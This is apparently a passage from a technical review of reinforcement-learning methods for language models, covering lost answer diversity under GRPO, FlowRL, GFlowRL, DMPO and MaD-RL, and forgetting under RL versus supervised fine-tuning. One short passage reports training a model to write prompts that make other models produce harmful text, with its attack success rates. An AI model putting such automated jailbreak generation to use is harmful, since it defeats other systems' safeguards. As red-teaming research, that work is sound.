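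A problem counts as "unsolved" if all 256 attempts fail, which can easily happen by chance when the problem is very hard. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. If each change between solved and unsolved were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 16 to 6 about 5% of the time. The losses at high α are therefore fairly good evidence that training made some problems harder for the model, but the gains at low α may be luck.

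These counts also don't directly measure the variety of proofs. Pass@256 depends only on the pass rate for each problem, so a model that could write only one proof of each theorem, and did so in a tenth of its attempts, would score almost 100%. Low α may protect coverage simply because it gives hard problems more weight. At α = 0, the loss is log(1/s), where s is the pass rate, so a fall from 2% to 1% increases the loss as much as a fall from 80% to 40%. Under REINFORCE, the fall from 80% to 40% increases the loss forty times as much as the fall from 2% to 1%. An algorithm with that weighting will sacrifice a few hard problems for better results on medium ones, even if it never narrows the range of proofs for any single problem.

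Premise entropy is better evidence about variety, and it fell sharply under GRPO without a penalty. However, Kruszewski and colleagues appear to compute it over all 256 attempts, including failed ones. Failed proofs can cite many different irrelevant lemmas, so some of the decline may come from the model failing less often.

### Whether the target or the divergence causes the loss

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the "true source of diversity loss" is the divergence, not the target. The filtered target keeps all the variety of the base model's valid proofs, and the tilted target of KL-penalized RL is nearly the same as the filtered target when β is small. They argue that if policies trained with RL still lose variety, the cause must be reverse KL, which lets a policy with limited capacity assign very little probability to parts of the target.

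Their own baselines can test the effect of the divergence's direction, because GRPO with β = 0.1 minimizes reverse KL to almost the same target that α-DPG at α = 0 approaches with forward KL. For a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, GRPO's tilted target passes 99.6% of the time and differs from α-DPG's filtered target by less than half a percentage point in total variation. If the direction of the divergence were the main cause, these two runs should differ greatly, but GRPO reached 60.7% and 87.0% with a premise entropy of 3.94, and α-DPG reached 61.8% and 88.0% with an entropy of 3.90.

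This comparison has two weaknesses. First, GRPO puts its penalty in the loss, so the effective β depends on how the code averages the penalty and the reward over tokens. Second, neither policy came close to the target. A policy that matched it exactly would solve every problem the base model can ever solve, so its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%. Both policies may have kept their variety because they had not moved far from the base model. A GRPO run without a penalty, stopped when its pass@1 reached 62%, might look similar, but Kruszewski and colleagues do not report pass@256 for such a checkpoint.

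The large loss of variety occurred in the GRPO run with no penalty, which has no unique target. With β = 0, every policy whose proofs always pass is optimal, including one that produces only a single proof per problem. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that at β = 0 "no safeguard remains to preserve diversity". The run therefore shows the effect of removing the penalty, not of minimizing reverse KL to a varied target.

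The formula for α-divergences makes the connection with β more exact. For α close to 1, the divergence from the filtered target is approximately

(1 − s)/(1 − α) + s·log s + s·KL(π_pass‖p).

For small β, reverse KL to the tilted target contains the same three terms with β in place of 1 − α. The two objectives differ only in terms that concern failing attempts, and these vanish as s approaches 1. Training with α = 0.999 is therefore much like KL-penalized RL with β = 0.001, and adjusting α near 1 has much the same effect as adjusting β. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.001 hardly changes the target, but it penalizes failure a hundred times as heavily relative to a loss of variety. This supports Kruszewski and colleagues' claim that a varied target does not guarantee a varied policy. It also suggests that a suitable β could prevent much of the loss of variety without a change from reverse to forward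 KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues reject the premise that reverse KL seeks single modes and forward KL covers them all, at least when the KL is a penalty toward the base model, because the direction of the penalty then helps determine the target. In their revised abstract, they state that their argument about concentrated targets, which applies when β is small and correct answers earn equal rewards, holds for both directions.

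Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss, so both sides can be right about the same model. Kruszewski and colleagues compare the trained policy with the base model, so by their standard a target that keeps the base model's proportions among valid proofs loses nothing. GX-Chen and colleagues want the policy to cover all the high-reward regions, which the same target fails to do whenever the base model already strongly favors one kind of proof.

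The Lean experiment also leaves out one of the mechanisms GX-Chen and colleagues describe. A learned reward model gives different scores to answers of similar quality, and a small β magnifies the differences. Lean gives every valid proof the same reward, so this mechanism cannot make the target favor one valid proof over another. Even if the divergence explained all the lost variety in Lean, the target could still be the main cause of lost variety in training with a learned reward model.

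*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a third explanation, which fits the GRPO results well. It attributes collapse to the maximization of expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as a force that merely opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each proof, converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and follows the exact gradient. For two valid proofs, REINFORCE then changes log(π₁/π₂) at the rate

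(π₁ − π₂)·(1 − s).

The more common proof's lead over the other keeps growing as long as the policy sometimes fails, even though both proofs earn the same reward. Under forward KL, the lead grows at the rate (p₁ − p₂) − (π₁ − π₂), which becomes negative if the difference between the two proofs' probabilities is larger under the policy than in the target.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability to prevent the collapse. The resulting weight, r/π, is the one DPG uses when the target is proportional to the reward alone. Outcomes with equal rewards would then become equally likely. That would be a poor target for Lean proofs, because valid proofs padded with useless steps vastly outnumber concise ones. Keeping the base model in the target avoids this problem but also preserves the base model's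 preferences.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually during training. If the resulting model kept more variety than one trained at high α from the start, the path of training would affect variety. If the two models ended up equally varied, the loss of variety would come from the best policy that the network can represent under each divergence. This test would help explain the effect of the divergence, but it cannot assess GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation because it uses the same target throughout.

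An easier test would measure the target directly. The base model's 256 attempts on each of 200 problems include about 28,000 valid proofs, which are samples from the filtered target for each problem. Researchers could compare the premise entropy of these proofs with that of an equal number of valid proofs from the GRPO policy. Similar values would mean that the target is narrow and that GRPO lost little of its variety. A much higher value for the base model's proofs would mean that training removed variety present in the target. The problem on which GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts would be a good place to start. The policy must give that proof a probability of about 96% to have an even chance of writing it 16 times out of 16, and Kruszewski and colleagues do not report whether its probability under the filtered target is also that high.

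To establish the cause, an experiment has to vary the target and the divergence separately. The two targets could be the tilted target at β = 0.1, which works with both directions of KL, and a flatter target of the kind that GX-Chen and colleagues build with their method, MARA. Researchers would train policies toward each target with both forward and reverse KL, using the same optimizer and several random seeds, and compare them at equal pass@1. The results would support Kruszewski and colleagues' explanation if variety depended mainly on the divergence, and GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation if it depended mainly on the target. Further runs with reverse KL at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 would show whether changing β alone can reproduce the trade-off that Kruszewski and colleagues obtained by changing α.

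## Reasoning models trained to match a reward distribution

Several methods for training models to reason in mathematics and code are also called "distribution matching", but most resemble DPG or α-DPG only loosely. FlowRL minimizes reverse KL, as KL-penalized RL does. Other methods match a distribution only within a small group of sampled answers, or only the shares of a few categories.

### FlowRL and the trajectory-balance loss

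*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of models that sample objects in proportion to a reward. The goal was for a reasoning model to use every good line of reasoning, including the rare ones that PPO and GRPO tend to neglect.

FlowRL's target distribution is usually written as exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where β is the inverse of the β in the FlowRL literature. This formula omits the base model, but the training loss includes it, so FlowRL actually trains toward the tilted target, which is the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(r(x)/β).

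Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which no one can compute. FlowRL therefore trains a small three-layer network alongside the policy to estimate log Z from the policy's internal representation of the prompt. The policy and this network then share one loss, called trajectory balance:

loss(x) = (log Z_φ + log(π(x)/a(x)) − r(x)/β)²,

where log Z_φ is the network's estimate. If the expression in brackets, the residual, is zero for every answer, then π(x) = a(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, and the policy matches the target.

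In the earlier example, the plain reply has base probability 0.9 and reward 0, and the good reply has base probability 0.1 and reward 1. With β = 1, log Z is 0.16. Before training, the residual is 0.16 for the plain reply and −0.84 for the good one. Moving both residuals toward zero lowers the plain reply's probability and raises the good reply's. Both reach zero when the good reply's probability is 23%, its share of the tilted target.

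*FlowRL* (2025), the preprint version, presents the squared loss as a practical substitute for minimizing a KL divergence directly. A short calculation shows how close the two are. If the answers come from the current policy, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the policy is

2·E_π[(log Z_φ + log(π(x)/a(x)) − r(x)/β)·∇log π(x)] = 2·∇KL(π‖p).

The estimate log Z_φ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it contributes zero to the gradient on average, as a baseline does. The remaining terms give the gradient of reverse KL to the tilted target, which is also the gradient of KL-penalized RL up to a constant factor.

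FlowRL changes the target and the estimator but still minimizes reverse KL, as its published abstract states, so a gain over GRPO is not evidence for forward KL. If the GRPO run has no KL penalty, the comparison partly tests whether including a reference model in the objective helps.

### Noise in place of the partition function

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that FlowRL became unstable at scale and attributed this to the network that estimates log Z. The policy starts from a well-trained model and needs only small changes, while the network starts from random weights and must learn a difficult function of the prompt in a few hundred updates. In FlowRL's public training logs, the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. GRPO's gradient norm never rose above about 6.

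To test whether the network was useful, Liu and colleagues replaced its output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy in mathematics was 36.2% with random numbers and 35.6% with the trained network. The gradient formula predicts this result, though they found it striking. On fresh samples, log Z_φ is only a baseline, so a random value that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged.

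A bad baseline can still add noise to individual updates. In the appendix, the random version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 44.7%, while standard FlowRL scored 48.4%. This gap is some evidence against the claim that the network contributes almost nothing, although each score appears to come from a single training run.

GFlowRL removes the network and uses the answers that GRPO already samples for each prompt, 16 in these experiments. It estimates log Z as the group's average of

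r(x)/β − log(π(x)/a(x)).

This is the penalized reward of Ziegler and colleagues divided by β. On fresh samples, the residual for an answer is therefore the group's average penalized reward minus the answer's own, divided by β. Without its other modifications, GFlowRL is a policy gradient on the KL-penalized reward, with the group average as a baseline. Liu and colleagues note that the group average is structurally similar to GRPO's group mean. They prove that a policy with zero loss matches the tilted target but don't claim that training will reach it.

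### The modifications that make GFlowRL work

The full GFlowRL method also weights samples to correct for differences between the policy that generated them and the one being trained, divides log-probability ratios by the answer's length, and clips large residuals. Without clipping, accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 40.9% to 37.0%. Liu and colleagues also report that an older loss, which minimizes the variance of the residuals within a group, barely improved on the untrained model. On fresh samples, that loss has the same gradient as GFlowRL without its modifications. Because the objective is the same, most of GFlowRL's improvement must come from the modifications or from other differences in training.

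Dividing by length changes the target. If every answer has 1,000 tokens, the target becomes that of KL-penalized RL with a β 1,000 times smaller. Liu and colleagues use an inverse temperature of 8, so the effective β is about 0.0001. With a pass/fail reward, a β this small makes the tilted target practically the same as the filtered target.

When answers vary in length, the target also favors longer correct ones. For example, if the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, a correct answer of typical length must become about ten times more likely, and the formula then makes a correct answer twice as long about a hundred times more likely. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion limited because answers within a group usually have similar lengths.

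Clipping may go further and remove most of the target's influence. The hyperparameter list gives clipping bounds of 0.2 and 0.28, under the same symbols as the paper's bounds on residuals. If those bounds apply to residuals, clipping would affect every answer at the start of training. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a mixed group of 16 answers, the smallest possible residual is 8/16, or 0.5, in absolute value. Every correct answer would then get −0.2 and every wrong answer +0.28, regardless of how the policy compares with the reference model. This would explain why accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as Liu and colleagues varied the inverse temperature from 1 to 15. It would also mean that GFlowRL, as they ran it, was close to ordinary reward maximization.

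Liu and colleagues also describe the bounds incorrectly. They say the wider bound leaves more room to raise an answer's probability, but in the printed loss a positive residual lowers that probability.

### Results from 7 to 235 billion parameters

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. The last two models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token (3 billion of 30 billion and 22 billion of 235 billion).

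| Model | Untrained | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7% | 38.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5% | 75.8% | did not converge | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3% | 82.4% | did not converge | 83.4% |

FlowRL also failed to converge when Liu and colleagues trained a model to write prompts that make other models produce harmful text. The model trained with GFlowRL succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on one benchmark and 79.5% on another, a few points above the best earlier attacker. Liu and colleagues trained the largest mathematics model for only 30 steps with GFlowRL, compared with 100 with GRPO.

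Liu and colleagues list a KL coefficient of zero for GRPO and the two flow-based methods, so none of the three used a separate KL penalty. The flow-based methods still had a reference model in their losses, while GRPO had nothing tying it to the base model. They mostly ran the baselines with default settings and report no search for better ones. PPO reached 43.3% on the 32-billion-parameter model, five points above GRPO, so even the choice between two reward-maximizing algorithms had a large effect.

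These tables are not an independent replication of FlowRL. Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL beat GRPO by 10.1 points and PPO by 5.1 in mathematics, and the 32-billion-parameter results of Liu and colleagues show the same differences. The competitive-programming ratings also match for all four methods that both groups list. The later paper probably reused the earlier scores, in which case the original GRPO baseline had no KL penalty either.

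Averaging 16 attempts estimates pass@1, so the mathematics results show an improvement in precision. Matching a tilted target more closely would not necessarily improve pass@1, because the target trades some reward for variety. The improvement more likely comes from more effective optimization and better generalization to new problems.

For coverage, the evidence comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

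| Method (7-billion-parameter model) | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| FlowRL | 37.4% | 56.3% |
| GFlowRL | 38.6% | 58.1% |

Both flow-based methods improved coverage, but their lead over GRPO was no larger with 16 attempts than with one. FlowRL led by 4.7 points with one attempt and 4.0 with 16, and GFlowRL led by 5.9 and 5.7. If greater variety were the main benefit, the lead should normally grow with more attempts.

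The difference is larger when variety is measured directly. OpenAI's o4-mini rated the diversity of each problem's 16 solutions from 1 to 5, and the ratings averaged 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. The flow-based models therefore seem to solve problems in more varied ways, but Liu and colleagues give no rating for the untrained model, so it's unclear whether training preserved existing variety or added to it. FlowRL and GFlowRL have nearly the same target, so the large difference between their ratings must come mostly from how they train toward it.

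Another comparison may overstate GFlowRL's advantage. Liu and colleagues used GFlowRL to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming and tested it against DeepCoder, which other researchers had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. The GFlowRL model's Codeforces rating was 2048, 112 points higher than DeepCoder's. Yet when each model had 16 attempts at each of 408 problems, GFlowRL solved 108 that DeepCoder did not, while the reverse happened on only two. One of the 108 needs only a few lines of arithmetic. GFlowRL solved it in 93% of attempts, but DeepCoder produced no executable code. A model with a rating near 1936 should rarely fail such a problem 16 times, so the difference may partly reflect a fault in how the evaluation ran DeepCoder or extracted its programs.

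### A matching term added to GRPO

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (May 2026) keeps the GRPO objective and adds a second loss that compares two distributions over a group of eight sampled answers. The target distribution, p, gives answer i a share proportional to exp(r_i/α), so answers with a higher reward r_i get larger shares. The other distribution, q, gives it a share proportional to exp(ℓ_i), where ℓ_i is the answer's average log-probability per token. The added loss is the mean squared difference between p and q, multiplied by a weight λ.

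The method, called DMPO, is meant to approximate forward KL without its unstable weights. The squared difference replaces the weight p/q with a coefficient between −1 and 1. But the loss covers only the answers in the group, so it can't restore a kind of solution that the policy no longer samples.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also means that the loss no longer targets the intended distribution. The paper claims that a perfect match would make the policy produce answers with probability proportional to exp(r/α). With the reported α of 1/15, an answer with reward 0.9 should then be 4.5 times as likely as one with reward 0.8. If both answers have 400 tokens, however, matching p requires their log-probabilities to differ by 1.5 per token, or 600 in total, which makes the better answer e⁶⁰⁰ times as likely. Real answers to one prompt rarely differ that much, so the added loss mainly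 makes better answers more likely and worse ones less likely, as GRPO already does. It can still support variety among answers with equal rewards, because it brings their average log-probabilities closer together.

The main experiments used problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. The success rate is the share of valid solutions. The quality ratio compares each solution with that of a conventional algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero. On a version of the benchmark with images, a 7-billion-parameter model obtained these results:

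| Method | Success rate | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| FlowRL | 58.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with a pass@k reward (best version) | 62.7% | 34.8% |
| DMPO, matching loss alone | 57.1% | 38.5% |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% |

Used alone, the matching loss was no better than GRPO, but combining the two improved quality by 4.7 points. On the text version, quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. In mathematics, average accuracy was 42.5% with GRPO, 44.5% with DMPO and 40.2% with FlowRL, so FlowRL's large advantage over GRPO did not carry over to this training setup.

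All methods used a KL coefficient of zero. The baselines shared one set of standard hyperparameters, whereas the paper reports five combinations of λ and α for DMPO on the same benchmark as the main result. Changing α from 1/15 to 1/20 lowered DMPO's quality ratio to 38.2%, about the same as GRPO's. The main text recommends quite different values of λ and α from those in the appendix. A few runs of GRPO with different learning rates or a KL penalty would have made the comparison fairer.

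Most of these gains are for a single answer. Coverage also improved, with the best of 16 answers reaching a quality ratio of 58.3% with DMPO and 51.9% with GRPO. A policy whose typical answer is better will also tend to have a better best answer, so this difference is weaker evidence of more varied solutions than the paper claims. DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, which the paper attributes to confident execution of distinct strategies. Counting the different routes or graph colorings among the 16 answers would have tested that explanation, and the solutions needed for the count were already available to the verifier.

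### Moral dilemmas

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) tested methods that preserve variety on moral dilemmas and did not find the expected advantage. Such methods might be expected to help even more there than in mathematics, because moral dilemmas often allow several defensible answers, while in mathematics many lines of reasoning can lead to one correct answer. The first author of *FlowRL* was among the researchers, so a poor implementation of FlowRL is less likely.

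Zhang and colleagues used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas with expert-written scoring criteria. A response gains points for meeting desirable criteria, such as considering everyone affected, and loses points for meeting undesirable ones, for a total between −1 and 1. Scoring every response with GPT-5 during training was too expensive, so they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its judgments. The smaller model agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on practical dilemmas and 69% of the time on dilemmas that call for a particular ethical theory.

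The table gives the average score of eight responses. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits and a different way of selecting training samples. REINFORCE++ is another policy-gradient method.

| Method | Practical, Qwen2.5-7B | Practical, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
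| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

DAPO scored highest in every column, and FlowRL beat both GRPO and PPO in every column. DAPO and GRPO both maximize reward, yet their scores are further apart than those of DAPO and FlowRL, so the details of the optimizer mattered more here than whether the method was designed to match a distribution. An experimenter who had compared FlowRL only with GRPO could have concluded that distribution matching was better for moral reasoning. Zhang and colleagues don't report a KL coefficient for the baselines or describe any tuning.

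Their explanation is that good answers to moral dilemmas resemble one another. They converted 500 high-reward responses per question into vectors that represent meaning and plotted them in two dimensions. In the six cases shown, responses to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while responses to dilemmas gathered in one. If so, a method that seeks a single kind of good answer would lose little on dilemmas, and FlowRL might devote capacity to less rewarding answers.

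The plots are weak evidence for this because they cover only a few questions, and the plotting method, t-SNE, can distort the sizes of clusters and the distances between them. The single cluster might also reflect the scoring criteria or the models rather than the range of good answers. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. All six printed responses, two each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++, list the same pros and cons and recommend an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

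The scores can't show whether variety is useful either. The average score of eight responses has the same expected value as the score of one response, so eight identical good answers score as well as eight different ones that are equally good. Zhang and colleagues interpret FlowRL's lower average as a sign that its diversity doesn't help with multiple samples. To test that, they would have to score the best of the eight responses or count the distinct positions that score well. Their results support the narrower conclusion that DAPO is the better choice for someone who needs one high-scoring response.

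### Choosing the shares of categories

In the MaD-RL experiments at Meta (September 2026), Kulkarni and colleagues specify the variety they want as the share of answers in each language or other category. These targets resemble those for biographies on GPT-2, but they need no fitted λ because the method rewards categories that appear too rarely in a group. A policy could still meet every target while writing only one solution per language.

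Their RL baseline is better matched than those in the FlowRL and DMPO comparisons. For each dataset, all runs started from the same model, trained for 1,200 steps with three random seeds, and used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. The baseline received a reward only for correct answers. The original model wrote almost all its mathematics in English and almost all its programs in Python, so the starting model was first given supervised training to use all five languages in roughly equal shares. Without this training, the missing languages would never have appeared in a group, and MaD-RL could not have rewarded them.

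The baseline lost much of the variety despite the penalty. It mostly wrote in Chinese on grade-school mathematics and in Spanish on competition mathematics, and it largely returned to Python for programs. These results are relevant to the dispute over whether the target or the training causes lost diversity. With a pass/fail reward and a small β, a language's share of the tilted target is proportional to its starting share times its accuracy. For one of five equally common languages to reach 90% of the target on a given problem, the model would have to be 36 times as accurate in that language as in the others. That is hard to believe for Chinese or Spanish on mathematics that the model can also do in English. It is more plausible for Python, because the model may rarely solve a hard problem in the other programming languages. The concentration in mathematics therefore probably arose during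 training, perhaps because the penalty was too weak to correct an early lead by one language.

MaD-RL brought the shares much closer to the chosen ones, but its pass@1 was usually lower than the baseline's. This may be partly because of how the method combines its two rewards. In the main experiments, an answer's reward is α times its correctness plus 1 − α times its reward for variety, with α between 0.55 and 0.90. Suppose α is 0.55, the target gives each language one fifth, and the method uses forward KL. A wrong answer in a language that appears once in a group of 16 then receives 0.45·(3.2 − 1), or 0.99, which is more than the 0.58 or so that a correct answer receives in a language that appears three times.

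With α = 0.90, the wrong answer receives 0.22 and the correct one about 0.91, so correctness matters more again. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried giving the variety reward only to correct answers. This removes the incentive to write wrong answers in rare languages, but if the model never answers correctly in a language, it gets no reward for using that language, however large the language's target share.

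## Which method forgets less

Fine-tuning can reduce the variety of a model's answers on the training task and also weaken its other abilities. A model trained to write database queries may become worse at mathematics or at refusing dangerous requests. The DPG papers present distribution matching as protection against forgetting, because the target contains the base model's distribution. Larger experiments seem to show the opposite. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that RL causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it associates RL with reverse KL and SFT with forward KL.

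Both claims can be true, because SFT and DPG minimize forward KL to different targets and usually learn from samples that different models wrote.

### RL and supervised fine-tuning compared

Chen and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each run used one task: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation with a given result. They then tested the model on the other two tasks, as well as on a set of mathematics problems and two safety datasets. In SFT, the model imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The RL runs used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

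The table gives results for the larger models in percentage points. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the training task. The drop is the average fall on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Method | IFEval gain | IFEval drop | MMLU gain | MMLU drop | Countdown gain | Countdown drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
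| Llama, 8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama, 8B | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, 7B | SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen, 7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

With the Llama model, GRPO gained more than SFT on MMLU and Countdown and caused no measurable forgetting, so greater learning does not explain SFT's forgetting in those two cases. On IFEval, SFT gained more than GRPO.

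Some of the largest drops in test scores may happen without a loss of knowledge. On AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. Since the SFT model lost every comparison, it had probably stopped writing ordinary replies. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite suggests that a carefully chosen prompt can recover such abilities.

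### The two-mode simulation

The result puzzled Chen and colleagues because forward KL is supposed to cover every mode of a target, while reverse KL may drop some. To explain it, they simulated fine-tuning with distributions over a single number. The target had an old mode at −3 representing existing knowledge, with 75% of the probability, and a new mode at 3.5 representing the task. Training stopped after 1,000 updates or once the policy's overlap with the new mode rose by 0.9.

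A policy with a single bell curve had to leave the old mode to reach the new one, and its overlap with the old mode fell by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. With two bell curves, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL and hardly at all under reverse KL, which moved the spare curve to the new mode and left the other in place. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the spare curve started further from the new mode. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-curve policy.

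However, the simulation changes the target along with the direction of the divergence. For forward KL, every training sample came from the new mode. The policy that best fits those samples has no old mode, and 0.12 is only the share that had disappeared when training stopped. The reverse-KL runs must have had the old mode in their target, because otherwise each sample from it would have incurred a penalty of more than 40, and the policy would have quickly stopped producing such samples. Forward KL to the whole mixture is lowest when the policy matches both modes exactly and so has forgotten nothing. The simulation therefore represents SFT on new data fairly, but it is not evidence against DPG.

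### Samples from the current policy

The experiments on language models suggest that GRPO forgets less than SFT because of the source of its samples. GRPO also differs from SFT in its KL penalty and advantage estimate. Setting the penalty coefficient β to zero left the balance between gain and drop about the same, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty generally did not explain the reduced forgetting. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's advantage estimate, mostly learned less but also forgot little outside IFEval.

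Chen and colleagues tested the remaining explanation, the source of the samples, with a method called Iterative-SFT. At the start of each epoch, the current model answers the training prompts, then trains on its own correct answers. Iterative-SFT matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy with little or no forgetting. Both methods use the same cross-entropy loss, so the direction of the divergence cannot explain the difference between them.

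In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached the same conclusion with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to answer chemistry questions. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, which compares correct answers with incorrect ones but takes both from other models, forgot about as much as SFT. Learning from incorrect answers therefore did not explain why RL forgot less.

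*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also attributes the difference between SFT and RL to the source of the samples. DPG minimizes forward KL but samples from the current policy, so if the source of the samples largely determines how much a model forgets, DPG should resemble RL more than SFT.

A second supervised baseline, Self-SFT, shows that the right target is not enough to prevent forgetting. The base model answers each training prompt five times, and its correct answers become the training data. These answers are samples from the filtered target, so Self-SFT uses forward KL and much the same target as DPG. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama was trained this way on MMLU, its accuracy on other tasks still fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points after SFT on the larger model's answers.

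But the Self-SFT model was far from the filtered target. Even raising accuracy from 1% to 99% requires a KL(a‖π) of only 4.5 if the policy keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones. Chen and colleagues estimate 39.3 for this model. Five answers per prompt represent a whole distribution poorly, and the model probably memorized them, as GPT-2 did when it trained on 4,100 texts that contained "amazing". The timing of the damage fits this explanation. If the other settings were equal, Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT had identical first epochs, so they could diverge only when Self-SFT repeated the same answers in its second epoch.

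### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They ran dozens of configurations and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, which is fairer than comparing single settings. Accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed under GRPO and declined under SFT.

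They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best was KL(a‖π), measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-classification experiment it explained 96%, compared with 93% for KL(π‖a) and at most 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. (Neither is the forward KL to a target that DPG minimizes.)

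The image experiment also comes closest to testing DPG's target on an unrelated skill. A three-layer network first learned to classify both digits and clothing. It then trained on digits alone, where any label of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. SFT with arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit, hurt the network's performance on clothing more than RL did. But SFT caused less forgetting than RL when the labels came from an "oracle" distribution, the always-correct distribution nearest the base model.

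The oracle distribution is the filtered target, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove the same result that Khalifa and colleagues used to justify that target. Training with forward KL to a target that contained the base model's distribution therefore did better than RL on an unrelated skill. However, the network had only ten possible outputs, so the training labels could represent the target well, whereas self-SFT had to represent a distribution over long texts with five samples.

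Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(a‖π) and the drop was 0.52, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. GRPO always had the smallest KL and the smallest drop. In four of six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the method with the smaller KL forgot more. Estimating each KL from only 100 examples may have weakened the correlation, as may pooling tasks whose answers differ in length. Still, distance from the base model seems to separate RL from SFT better than it ranks two methods that have both moved far from it.

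*RL's Razor* also proves that policy gradient with a pass/fail reward converges to the always-correct policy nearest the starting point, even without a penalty. The proof assumes that each round of training fits the policy completely, or nearly so, to its current correct answers. Ordinary gradient steps are much smaller, and they widen the more common correct answer's lead, as in the earlier example of two valid proofs. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a wrong answer with 70%. The nearest always-correct policy keeps the 2 to 1 ratio between the correct answers. With ordinary gradient steps and the same kind of policy as in the earlier example, the ratio grows to about 5 to 1 by the time the policy is right 90% of the time. RL can thus preserve other skills and still lose variety on the task it is used to train, as GRPO without a penalty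 did on Lean.

### A penalty on mastered prompts

*The Choice of Divergence* proposes DPH-RL, which penalizes divergence from the base model, measured by forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence. Before training, the base model answers each prompt eight times. Prompts with at least six correct answers (seven for Qwen models) go into a "near-perfect" set, and the rest go into an exploration set. On exploration prompts, the policy maximizes the reward with no penalty. On near-perfect prompts, it only minimizes its divergence from the base model, using stored correct answers.

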